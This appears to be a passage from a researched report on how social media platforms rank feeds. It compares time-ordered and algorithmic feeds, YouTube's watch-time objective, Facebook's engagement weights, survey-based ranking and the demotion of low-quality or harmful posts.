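| Instagram, 2020 | Untrustworthy content | −10% | +20% | +8% |
| TipTop, 2023 | Toxic posts | −14% | −15% | −27% |

On Twitter, abusive posts made up a slightly larger share of the time-ordered feed, but people with that feed saw so many fewer posts that their total exposure to abuse fell by about a third. Bandy and Lazovich also found higher total exposure in the ranked feed. The time-ordered feed is therefore better for reducing the number of insults a person reads, but the ranked feed might be better for the quality of an hour on Twitter.

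On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose too much for reduced use to offset, so total exposure increased. But with the largest correction for the emergency measures, the total would have risen by only about 3%. Time order could therefore have caused a large increase in misinformation exposure or almost none, depending on how the dispute over those measures is resolved. If users scrolled faster, as the other tests suggest, views fell by less than time spent, and the true totals would be higher than these estimates.

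TipTop is the only platform in the table where both the share and the total fell. This may be because its feed still selected posts to suit the average user's tastes, while time order gives more space to whoever posts most.

### Political attitudes and the effect of earlier exposure

In the 2020 experiment, three months with a time-ordered feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization, disagreement about issues or political knowledge. This gives little support to the many critics who hope that such feeds will reduce political hostility. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, said the results added to the evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms don't cause harmful polarization by themselves.

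The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion. The participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and Klepper reports that the researchers said they couldn't assess the effects of that longer exposure. Switching off an algorithm shows only what happens when people stop using it.

Gauthier and colleagues tested switching users both to and from the algorithmic feed on X in the summer of 2023. The survey company YouGov recruited American users and paid them to keep either the algorithmic or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed the study. Beforehand, 76% had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the time-ordered one. About 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

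Switching from the time-ordered feed to the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithm to time order had no significant effect on any of these views. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect, because about 3,760 participants had started with the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 with the time-ordered one.

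Engagement showed a similar but weaker asymmetry. It rose by 0.14 SD when people gained the algorithm and fell by 0.06 SD when they lost it, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists, especially relative to news organizations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had returned to time order. At the end of the study, a time-ordered feed would have shown these people 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had kept time order throughout.

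A platform can turn off its ranking algorithm without undoing all of its influence, because users still follow accounts the algorithm suggested. A time-ordered feed might therefore affect new users quite differently from people who have spent ten years following an algorithm's suggestions.

The asymmetry may also have arisen because people who had deliberately chosen the time-ordered feed differed from those who kept the default. They were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree, for example. The researchers found that the results held up after adjusting for such characteristics, but couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

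The asymmetry also doesn't explain everything about the 2020 results. In the X experiment, gaining the algorithm for seven weeks didn't change affective polarization, and neither did losing it. The political shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter's algorithm already boosted right-wing parties somewhat more than left-wing ones, although Cunningham notes that this pattern didn't hold for individual politicians.

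Feeds can still affect people's feelings in the moment. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after they read individual tweets. They felt warmer toward their own side and colder toward the other after reading tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a time-ordered feed. These reactions may fade quickly, or add up too slowly to appear in a study lasting a few months.

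The main feed is also only part of what people see. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a browser extension recorded what users saw on X and gave each of them a week with the algorithmic timeline and a week with the time-ordered one. Participants saw more than a thousand tweets a week on average, and over half came from outside the timeline, so reordering it would leave much of what they saw unchanged.

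### If everyone used time order

In all the experiments described so far, creators continued to write for ranked feeds. The former employee who described the unnamed company's test argues that this makes time order look worse than it would be in the long run. A ranking algorithm lets accounts publish huge numbers of mediocre posts with little penalty, because it shows people only the best of them. Anyone who suddenly loses the algorithm sees all those posts. If no one had ever had the algorithm, fewer accounts would post that way.

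This is plausible, but time order also gives people a reason to post often, since every new post goes straight to the top of followers' feeds. Posting would fall only if users unfollowed accounts that posted too much. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger, because none of them moved all of a platform's users to time order at once.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) gives a partial answer, using a model of how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, and another determines which of those posts the user retweets. To simulate time order, the researchers changed only the first part.

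When every simulated user switched to time order, they spread their retweets across a wider range of accounts, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more. This happened in every month studied, and engagement fell only modestly. An experiment on individual users could easily miss this, because the change is in the structure of the whole network and may not alter anyone's opinions.

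The model reproduced engagement well (simulated and real monthly values had a correlation of 0.86) but the separation between audiences less well (0.61). It also held the number of posts from each politician and outlet fixed, so it estimates what happens when all readers switch together, but not whether the accounts they follow would start to post more or less.

### Is less use a cost or a benefit?

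In September 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told journalists in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a time-ordered feed, and that satisfaction scores also fall sharply. He said companies, brands and publishers end up filling the feed. Australia was then considering a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that supporters of the law want engagement to fall because they see heavy use as the problem. Constantin takes the point about brands more seriously but blames Instagram, because its ranked feed had rewarded professional accounts for posting so much.

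Mosseri's 50% figure is much larger than the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in the 2020 experiment, but it measures engagement, which can fall much more than time. On Facebook in 2018, interactions fell by about 20% and time by 3%. Mosseri also said "as much as", so the typical fall may be smaller. Instagram has also changed since 2020, and a feed that depends more on recommendations would lose more without them. The 50% figure is therefore possible, but Constantin's report doesn't give the sample or duration of the tests behind it.

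The reply about reduced use is persuasive on that point, but it doesn't answer Mosseri's claim about users' satisfaction. Some independent evidence supports that claim. Facebook users hid 50% more posts when they lost the ranked feed. People may hide posts for other reasons, but such a large increase suggests that many disliked what they saw.

Daily use gives Mosseri some further support. Ranked feeds usually increase the time people spend on a platform and slightly increase the number of daily users. By the test Kleinberg and colleagues proposed, this suggests the feeds offer people something of value. The evidence is weak, though, because people may also return out of habit or because their friends are there.

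The choice of feed seems to have little effect on people's lives. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in well-being when people gained or lost X's algorithm. A time-ordered feed could therefore be less satisfying to use without making people noticeably less happy. If a limit is meant to reduce total time on social media, changing one platform may reduce it by less than the time saved on that platform, since people in the 2020 experiment spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube.

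## Changing the objective: watch time, social interaction and user surveys

A platform that changes its ranking algorithm's objective keeps the algorithm's ability to match posts to people, most of which it would lose by switching to a time-ordered feed. When YouTube switched to watch time in 2012 and Facebook to meaningful social interactions (MSI) in 2018, each accepted a fall in a number it had treated as a sign of success. Several platforms now also rank posts partly by predicting how users would answer survey questions about those posts.

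### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team put views above everything else. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the engineers trained the recommendation algorithm to maximize clicks, and views surged. But they noticed that people were switching quickly between videos. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would leave and try another video, and YouTube would count each failed attempt as a view.

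On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it recommended. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people visited the site. In a post for creators later that year, YouTube said it now favored videos that increased a viewer's total watch time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that YouTube then began ranking search results in a similar way.

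YouTube told creators that total watch time had risen immediately. But Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, even though average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fell by 20%, that 17% rise in time per video would leave total viewing about 7% lower. YouTube could count every minute itself, but its announcement gave no figure for the increase.

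The long-run evidence is clearer for viewing than for retention. By 2015 YouTube was reporting that watch time had grown by 50% a year since the switch. Cunningham and colleagues say that retention also rose in the long term, but the source they cite, Goodrow's 2021 YouTube post on the recommendation system, mentions the drop in views and doesn't mention any change in retention. A gain is plausible, because people who keep landing on misleading videos have a reason to stop using the site. But none of these accounts compares YouTube's users with a group that kept the old ranking, and Facebook's video service was also growing fast in those years, so some of YouTube's growth may have had other causes.

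Creators noticed the change at once. Goodrow remembered a call from a man who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and now couldn't pay his mortgage. Others tried to work out how to rank higher under the new system. Some made their videos shorter, so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and some made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither approach would work reliably, because it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session.

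Session length is also a flawed measure of user welfare. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions can triple in length while the user's welfare falls to zero. Goodrow said he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Critics inside and outside the company made the more serious complaint that ranking by watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*). YouTube has replied that it has no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average. That doesn't fully answer the critics, since a video that bores most people can still hold a small audience for hours.

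YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to focus on "satisfaction", which it estimated from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it also had an internal measure called "quality watch time", though Bergen and Shaw found that the company hadn't decided what "quality" meant.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction between friends and family over professionally made videos and articles. Until then, Facebook's product managers had aimed to help people find relevant content. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

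According to internal documents, Facebook had another reason for adopting MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff never worked out exactly why, but they feared that users might eventually leave. With MSI, Facebook was therefore sacrificing viewing time but also trying to revive the kinds of engagement it was losing.

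Facebook measured its success with points. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text, was worth 5. A significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two comments would earn 160 points. A post with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 15 comments from people arguing would earn 520.

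The change affected use of the platform roughly as Facebook had predicted. Time spent fell, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 found that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz don't give the size of these effects. If executives care most about retention, Facebook gave up some of users' time to protect the number of daily users, which it valued more.

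Users' welfare barely changed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 2018 holdout test, MSI ranking increased the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5% (for example, from 20% to 20.1% of users). Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If it divided the sample evenly, the survey could reliably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. Facebook's own evidence therefore does not support the claim that the change would make people feel better, at least for effects on individual users over six months.

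But in other surveys, which Facebook's data scientists ran repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. This is compatible with the small gain in the holdout test, because any worse material that publishers made in response to MSI would also have reached users with the old ranking. The surveys can't show that this happened, since other events that year may have affected people's opinions of Facebook.

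### How publishers and political parties responded

In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about the new ranking. A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed struggled to find an audience for its posts about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

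BuzzFeed had an interest in blaming the algorithm, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's researchers heard much the same from political parties. In an internal report from April 2019, they described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that it had gone from 50% negative posts to 80% in response to the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions toward those that did better on the platform.

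Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, gave Hendrix (2024) a similar account in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He said many publishers had reported publishing things they weren't proud of because of Meta's incentives.

These are mostly people's reports of their own behavior, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a measurement from Spain, where insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, before MSI, so much of the increase may have come from the conflict. There is good evidence that some suppliers deliberately made their content angrier, but nobody seems to have measured how much angrier this made an average user's feed.

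Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to reshares, where they found far more misinformation, toxicity and violent content than elsewhere. One component of the new ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post because it was likely to start arguments among strangers, although the original aim was to bring friends and family together.

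By 2020 Facebook was also judging proposed fixes to MSI by their effect on MSI. It had removed the boost for long reshare chains from some political and health posts. When staff proposed removing it more widely, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if it reduced MSI by much, according to an internal memo.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, defended the new ranking by saying it wasn't the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divides had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization in general, but the company's own researchers had made a narrower claim about what publishers and parties chose to post. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had an integrity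 team to find and reduce the damage. That was true, but the team could only propose fixes, and executives sometimes rejected them.

### The angry reaction

The emoji weights are the best-documented case of Facebook correcting its objective. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook began counting each reaction emoji as five likes in 2017 because it believed a reaction took more effort and signaled a stronger response. But a strong response can also be negative. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this made Facebook show similar posts more often.

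In 2018 Facebook cut the ranking weight of all reactions to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The company cut the weight of reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, and that September it set the weight of "angry" to zero. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

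A likely reason the change had so little downside is that angry reactions were rare. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes. Facebook changed other weights around the same time, so the change to "angry" may not account for the whole improvement. For example, it raised the weight of "love" and "sad" to two likes each and stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, typing a period under a post had counted as much as 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed.

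### Ranking by predicted survey answers

Watch time and MSI both infer what users value from their behavior, while item-level surveys ask them directly. YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It trains a model to predict these ratings, and keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions against. YouTube also adjusts the weight of other signals for each person, so if someone shares everything they watch, including videos they rate badly, their shares count for little.

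The main technical difficulty with surveys is that few people answer them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. It shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a response, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the more plentiful data on clicks and watch time would outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own small part of the model, which behavioral data can't overwrite. They also trained the main ranking to place videos that users called satisfying above those they didn't.

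Facebook asked users whether a post was "worth your time". In 2020 it added the predicted answers to its ranking of political content for a 15-day test, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It also tried ranking with predicted dislikes, which it estimated from small negative signals such as taps on the "X" that hides a post. According to a 2022 internal analysis, using these predictions raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and the share of people saying that posts led to useful political discussions by 4.3%. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but a platform can still learn a good deal from them.

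More recent tests have used a wider range of questions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a short video matches the user's interests. In *Retentive Relevance*, also from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The table compares these tests with Kuaishou's, which covered two parts of its service.

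| Test | What the survey asked | User feedback | Use | Harmful or reported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7 days | Satisfied with this video? | "Satisfied" +0.5% and +0.9% | Watch time +0.5% and +0.6% | Not given |
| Meta, over 10 million users | Does it match your interests? | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Engagement +5.2% | Rule violations −0.3% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, 14 days | Likely to return for more like this? | "Not interested" feedback −2.6% | Sessions +0.03% | Reported content −1.4% |

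In all three tests, user feedback improved and use rose. This suggests that a better objective need not reduce use, though companies have little reason to publish tests that went badly. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues could find no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking helps retention. The three tests add to the public evidence, but they cover only short periods. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years, so results from one or two weeks may not predict long-term effects.

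Harmful content on Reels fell far less than ratings improved, which makes sense because a video can match someone's interests and still break the rules. Facebook's 12% reduction in misinformation came from a different question, applied only to political posts.

### Why wording matters

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues asked users in 18 countries one of three questions: whether a video was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or whether they were likely to return for more like it. Each question went to a separate sample of roughly 59,000 to 76,000 users. The researchers then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Their model was right 78.0% of the time without any survey answer and 83.0% of the time with the answer about returning. The other two questions left its accuracy almost unchanged.

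Even so, people may not know which videos will bring them back. Someone who opens an app every morning will probably say they are likely to return, whatever they have just watched. The model accounted for users' past activity, which removes some of this effect but perhaps not all. When Bakhshi and colleagues used the predicted answers in the ranking, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the increase.

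The question about returning also concerns the platform's goal, which is retention. People who can't stop scrolling could truthfully answer that they are very likely to come back, while wishing they weren't. The "worth your time" question is closer to what users would want to know on reflection, even though it was useless for predicting next-day visits. A company that chooses its survey by how well it predicts retention may therefore discard the question that is more informative about users' welfare.

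The wording of a survey question also affects how well the answers distinguish between posts. People consider most posts "worth their time", so YouTube once offered a scale from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Facebook also asked whether posts were "good for the world". Former employees have said the company chose this question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Asking about the world encourages people to set aside their own enjoyment, but it also gives the company an innocuous reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote.

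The timing of a survey also affects who answers it. Kuaishou surveys users only after they have watched at least seven seconds or half of a video, which leaves out people who disliked it immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues surveyed people who skipped a video as well as those who watched it.

### Why users may rate misinformation as informative

Cunningham reports that people often call misinformation "informative" and "worth my time". His explanation is that the most tempting headlines are disproportionately false, because dishonest publishers can use any headline they can imagine while honest ones are limited to true headlines. Readers learn to distrust tempting headlines but can't tell which ones are false. In his model, a headline twice as tempting as one that just begins to raise suspicion has a 50% chance of being false, and at four times as tempting the chance is 75%.

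A survey corrects this only if people notice that they were misled. The viewer who wanted fight footage knows immediately that the video was misleading and can give it one star, but someone who believes a false story about a vaccine thinks they have learned something important. Misinformation also often supports the reader's existing political views, which makes it more pleasant to read and less likely to arouse suspicion.

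"Worth your time" reduced misinformation by 12%, possibly just because misinformation was less strongly correlated with survey answers than with predicted engagement. Suppose, in Cunningham's statistical model, that misinformation has a correlation of 0.3 with predicted engagement and 0.1 with predicted survey answers, and that the two predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. If the platform shows the top 10% of posts by predicted engagement, they average 0.53 SD more misinformation than all available posts. Ranking by the sum of the two predictions lowers this to 0.42 SD, a reduction of a fifth, even though users in this example rate misinformation as slightly more worthwhile than other posts. Ranking by predicted survey answers alone would still leave misinformation 0.18 SD above average.

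On these assumptions, surveys can reduce the harm that engagement causes but can't bring misinformation down to its share of the pool. To do that, a platform needs information beyond its users' opinions. YouTube says people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and it uses trained human evaluators to identify such videos so that it can limit how often it recommends them.

### How people exploit a better measure

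Each of these objectives corrected a fault in the one before it. Ranking by watch time removed the reward for misleading thumbnails, MSI favored conversation over passive viewing, and surveys made it possible to distinguish an enjoyable hour from a regretted one. Each improvement lasted as long as people couldn't easily produce the new signal without the value it was supposed to represent. Anyone could type a one-character comment, and a political party could provoke hundreds of real comments with a single insult. Holding a viewer's attention for 20 minutes is harder, though YouTube still has to deal with videos that keep people waiting for a payoff that never comes.

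Surveys are harder to exploit because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. Members of a group that wants to suppress a video can all press "dislike", but they can't all arrange to receive the survey. Bergen and Shaw still describe coordinated campaigns of negative survey responses, as well as loyal fans who give glowing answers. Extreme channels mostly attract people who already agree with them, so creators can earn excellent ratings by telling a narrow audience what it wants to hear. The researcher Becca Lewis pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

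None of the recent survey tests could have detected creators adapting in this way. The Kuaishou test ran for one week on about 5% of traffic, and the *Retentive Relevance* test ran for two weeks, so creators had little reason to change what they made. MSI also looked successful in Facebook's August 2018 tests, before Peretti sent his email that fall and the internal report on political parties followed in April 2019.

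YouTube now tries not to depend on any one measure. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said that the weight on each signal varies between people and situations. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike on a phone, where it is easier to give one. Without a fixed formula, creators have less to optimize for and outsiders have less to inspect. Outsiders could judge the single weight Facebook gave the angry reaction, but YouTube's ranking has no single set of weights to check.

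## Demoting low-quality, harmful and political content

People often rate misinformation highly in surveys, so platforms also use other evidence to decide which posts to demote. The simple model suggests demoting low-quality posts can bring people back more often, while demoting harmful posts that people enjoy should reduce use somewhat. Tests at YouTube and Facebook mostly fit this pattern. Facebook also tried demoting politics as a whole, with worse results.

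### From a classifier score to a demotion

YouTube has human evaluators rate channels and videos using published guidelines, with doctors and other experts helping on specialist subjects. To find "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules, the evaluators consider whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, among other things. YouTube combines their answers into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline. It then trains a model to predict the evaluators' ratings, applies it to every video on the site, and demotes those the model classifies as borderline.

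According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, Facebook used a classifier to select suspected falsehoods for outside fact-checkers to review, and showed a post lower in people's feeds if the fact-checkers rated it false. Facebook told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that it worked with more than 80 fact-checking organizations, and that it would lift a demotion if a publisher corrected the story or successfully disputed the rating. The Verge reports that Facebook also demotes some posts before a person has reviewed them, including those its systems have flagged as possible rule violations.

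A platform has to choose the score above which it treats a post as harmful (the threshold) and how far to lower the posts that exceed it (the strength). The threshold matters a great deal when harm is rare, and YouTube says borderline videos are a fraction of 1% of what people watch.

Suppose that 500 of every 100,000 views go to borderline videos. With a low threshold, the classifier flags 90% of those views but also 1% of the others, so only 31% of the flagged views are borderline. With a high threshold, it flags 60% of the borderline views and 0.1% of the others, so 75% of the flagged views are borderline. The table shows the effect of combining these thresholds with demotions of different strengths.

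| Threshold | Cut in flagged views | Borderline views removed | Other views removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 240 | 80 |
| Low | 50% | 225 | 498 |
| Low | 80% | 360 | 796 |

Lowering the threshold while keeping the 80% cut removes another 120 borderline views, but also another 716 views of harmless videos. The platform can reduce the loss of harmless views by using a weaker demotion, as in the second row, but this also removes fewer borderline views.

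Mistakes of this kind are easy to make with satire. Facebook once reduced the reach of Reductress, a site that makes fun of clickbait in women's magazines, for "repeated sharing of clickbait". The Verge reports that one of the offending headlines was a joke about an ethical brand that sells only one T-shirt.

Outsiders can rarely check the strength of a demotion. Facebook published a list of what it demotes in September 2021, but didn't say how much each demotion reduces a post's distribution. Facebook officials told The Verge they worried that more detail would help people evade the system. The list has also been inaccurate. According to the change log of Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Meta corrected an entry about fake accounts in October 2024 because it hadn't used that demotion since 2022.

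### Low-quality content

In 2015 YouTube noticed that sensational, tabloid-style videos were appearing on people's homepages, and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Cristos Goodrow's account, in which watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen above a holdout group's after three months. In a later post for YouTube, Goodrow put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. If that figure is an average that includes the early loss, the gain in the later weeks must have been closer to 0.9%.

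Facebook's two-year test of a ranking with fewer quality terms suggests the same conclusion. Most of the effect came from removing the penalties on clickbait and on "ad farms", which are pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, users whose feeds lacked these penalties were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but their activity later fell below everyone else's. Cunningham and colleagues don't say by how much.

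A company relying only on a typical launch test would probably have rejected both demotions. Readers click on a misleading headline immediately, and their disappointment affects only later decisions about whether to open the app.

Facebook's test probably understates the benefit of the penalties. The company still demoted clickbait for everyone outside the holdout, so publishers had little reason to produce more of it.

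Low-quality posts also compete with original ones. Leaked 2019 analyses by Jeff Allen at Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already done well. Cunningham thinks that Facebook alienated good creators by letting copied material spread, and that many took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. He also thinks that paying creators often backfired because it attracted people who mainly wanted the money. If he is right, demoting copies may help a platform keep creators as well as readers, but an experiment on individual readers can't measure the effect on creators.

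Starting in 2021, Facebook published lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links in the United States. The Integrity Institute, an organization for people who work on platform safety, found that 60–80% of the posts failed a basic quality check in 2021 and 2022, for example because they came from anonymous accounts, were unoriginal or broke Facebook's rules. Stepanov (2022), in *Widely Viewed Content Report, Third Quarter 2022*, credited the lists with helping Facebook improve its content. As the company's head of integrity, Stepanov had an interest in reporting progress, but such lists do let outsiders see whether spam still reaches the top of the feed.

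Deciding what counts as low quality takes judgment, even for posts that almost nobody defends. When Facebook announced its penalty on ad farms in 2017, it said it was looking for pages with little "substantive content" and with disruptive, shocking or malicious ads, but Fortune (2017) pointed out that it didn't explain what counted as substantive. Facebook also used measures that don't require anyone to read the page, such as "click gap", which takes account of how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere, and "broad trust", which measures how varied the people engaging with a source are.

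### Harmful posts that attract people

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company's engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

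The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good apart from the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach." The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook launched it.

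Facebook's broad, weak demotion reduced use less than its narrow, strong one, even though the arithmetic in the table shows that such a demotion affects more harmless posts. This may be because people miss some posts much more than others. The strong version pushed down the posts most likely to be bad for the world, and many of those were probably very popular. A weak penalty mostly replaces a post with another that scored nearly as well. The simple model gives a similar result. In its example of sensitive content, removing the first half of the excess gave up about 4% of the retention gain, and removing the rest gave up another 7%.

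Roose and colleagues don't say how much sessions fell. Cunningham writes that moderating sensitive content typically changes retention by about 0.1% or less. Even 0.1% of two billion daily users is two million people. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, and it is consistent with the internal summary, since Facebook kept the goal of showing fewer such posts and gave up only the version that reduced sessions.

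YouTube took a stronger approach to borderline videos. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming the Earth is flat. The change would affect less than 1% of the site's videos. People could still find these videos through search, and YouTube might still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) reported that the company had made more than 30 such changes, and that US watch time of borderline videos from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by 70%. By March 2021 YouTube had extended the changes to other countries.

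The 70% figure compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January, and it covers only recommendations of channels that the viewer didn't subscribe to. The Washington Post reported it more broadly, as a fall in the average time Americans spent on borderline videos from any source, and noted that YouTube hadn't released the underlying figures.

Total watch time of borderline videos probably fell by much less than the 70% drop in watch time from non-subscribed recommendations. YouTube said in 2021 that these videos got most of their views from other sources, such as search and subscriptions. If that was already true of watch time in the fall of 2019, and viewing from those other sources hadn't changed, then non-subscribed recommendations supplied at most 77% of borderline viewing before the change. Cutting them by 70% would have reduced the total by at most 54%.

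The *YouTube Regrets Report* by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, describes how volunteers in 91 countries flagged 3,362 videos that they regretted watching between July 2020 and May 2021. Misinformation was among the most common complaints, and 71% of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. Volunteers still found harmful videos in their recommendations after the 2019 demotion, but the project began too late to show whether recommendations had improved. The 71% figure alone also doesn't show that recommended videos were worse than others, because recommendations supply a large part of what people watch.

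YouTube hasn't published the demotion's effect on total watch time. The direct loss must have been small, because borderline videos made up less than 1% of viewing and people presumably replaced some of them with something else. In 2021, YouTube's goal was to keep views of borderline videos that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. A platform can accept a strong demotion much more easily when it affects so little of what people watch.

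### Facebook's emergency changes in 2020

In November 2020 Facebook said that political news made up 6% of what the average American user saw in the feed, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The company was then in the middle of its most ambitious attempt to change which political posts people saw.

Soon after the presidential election, Facebook employees showed Mark Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading quickly. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that the company assigned to each publisher and that normally had little influence on the feed. Zuckerberg agreed, and Roose and colleagues report that CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible.

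Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, replied that Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. The company reversed the boost in December, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*.

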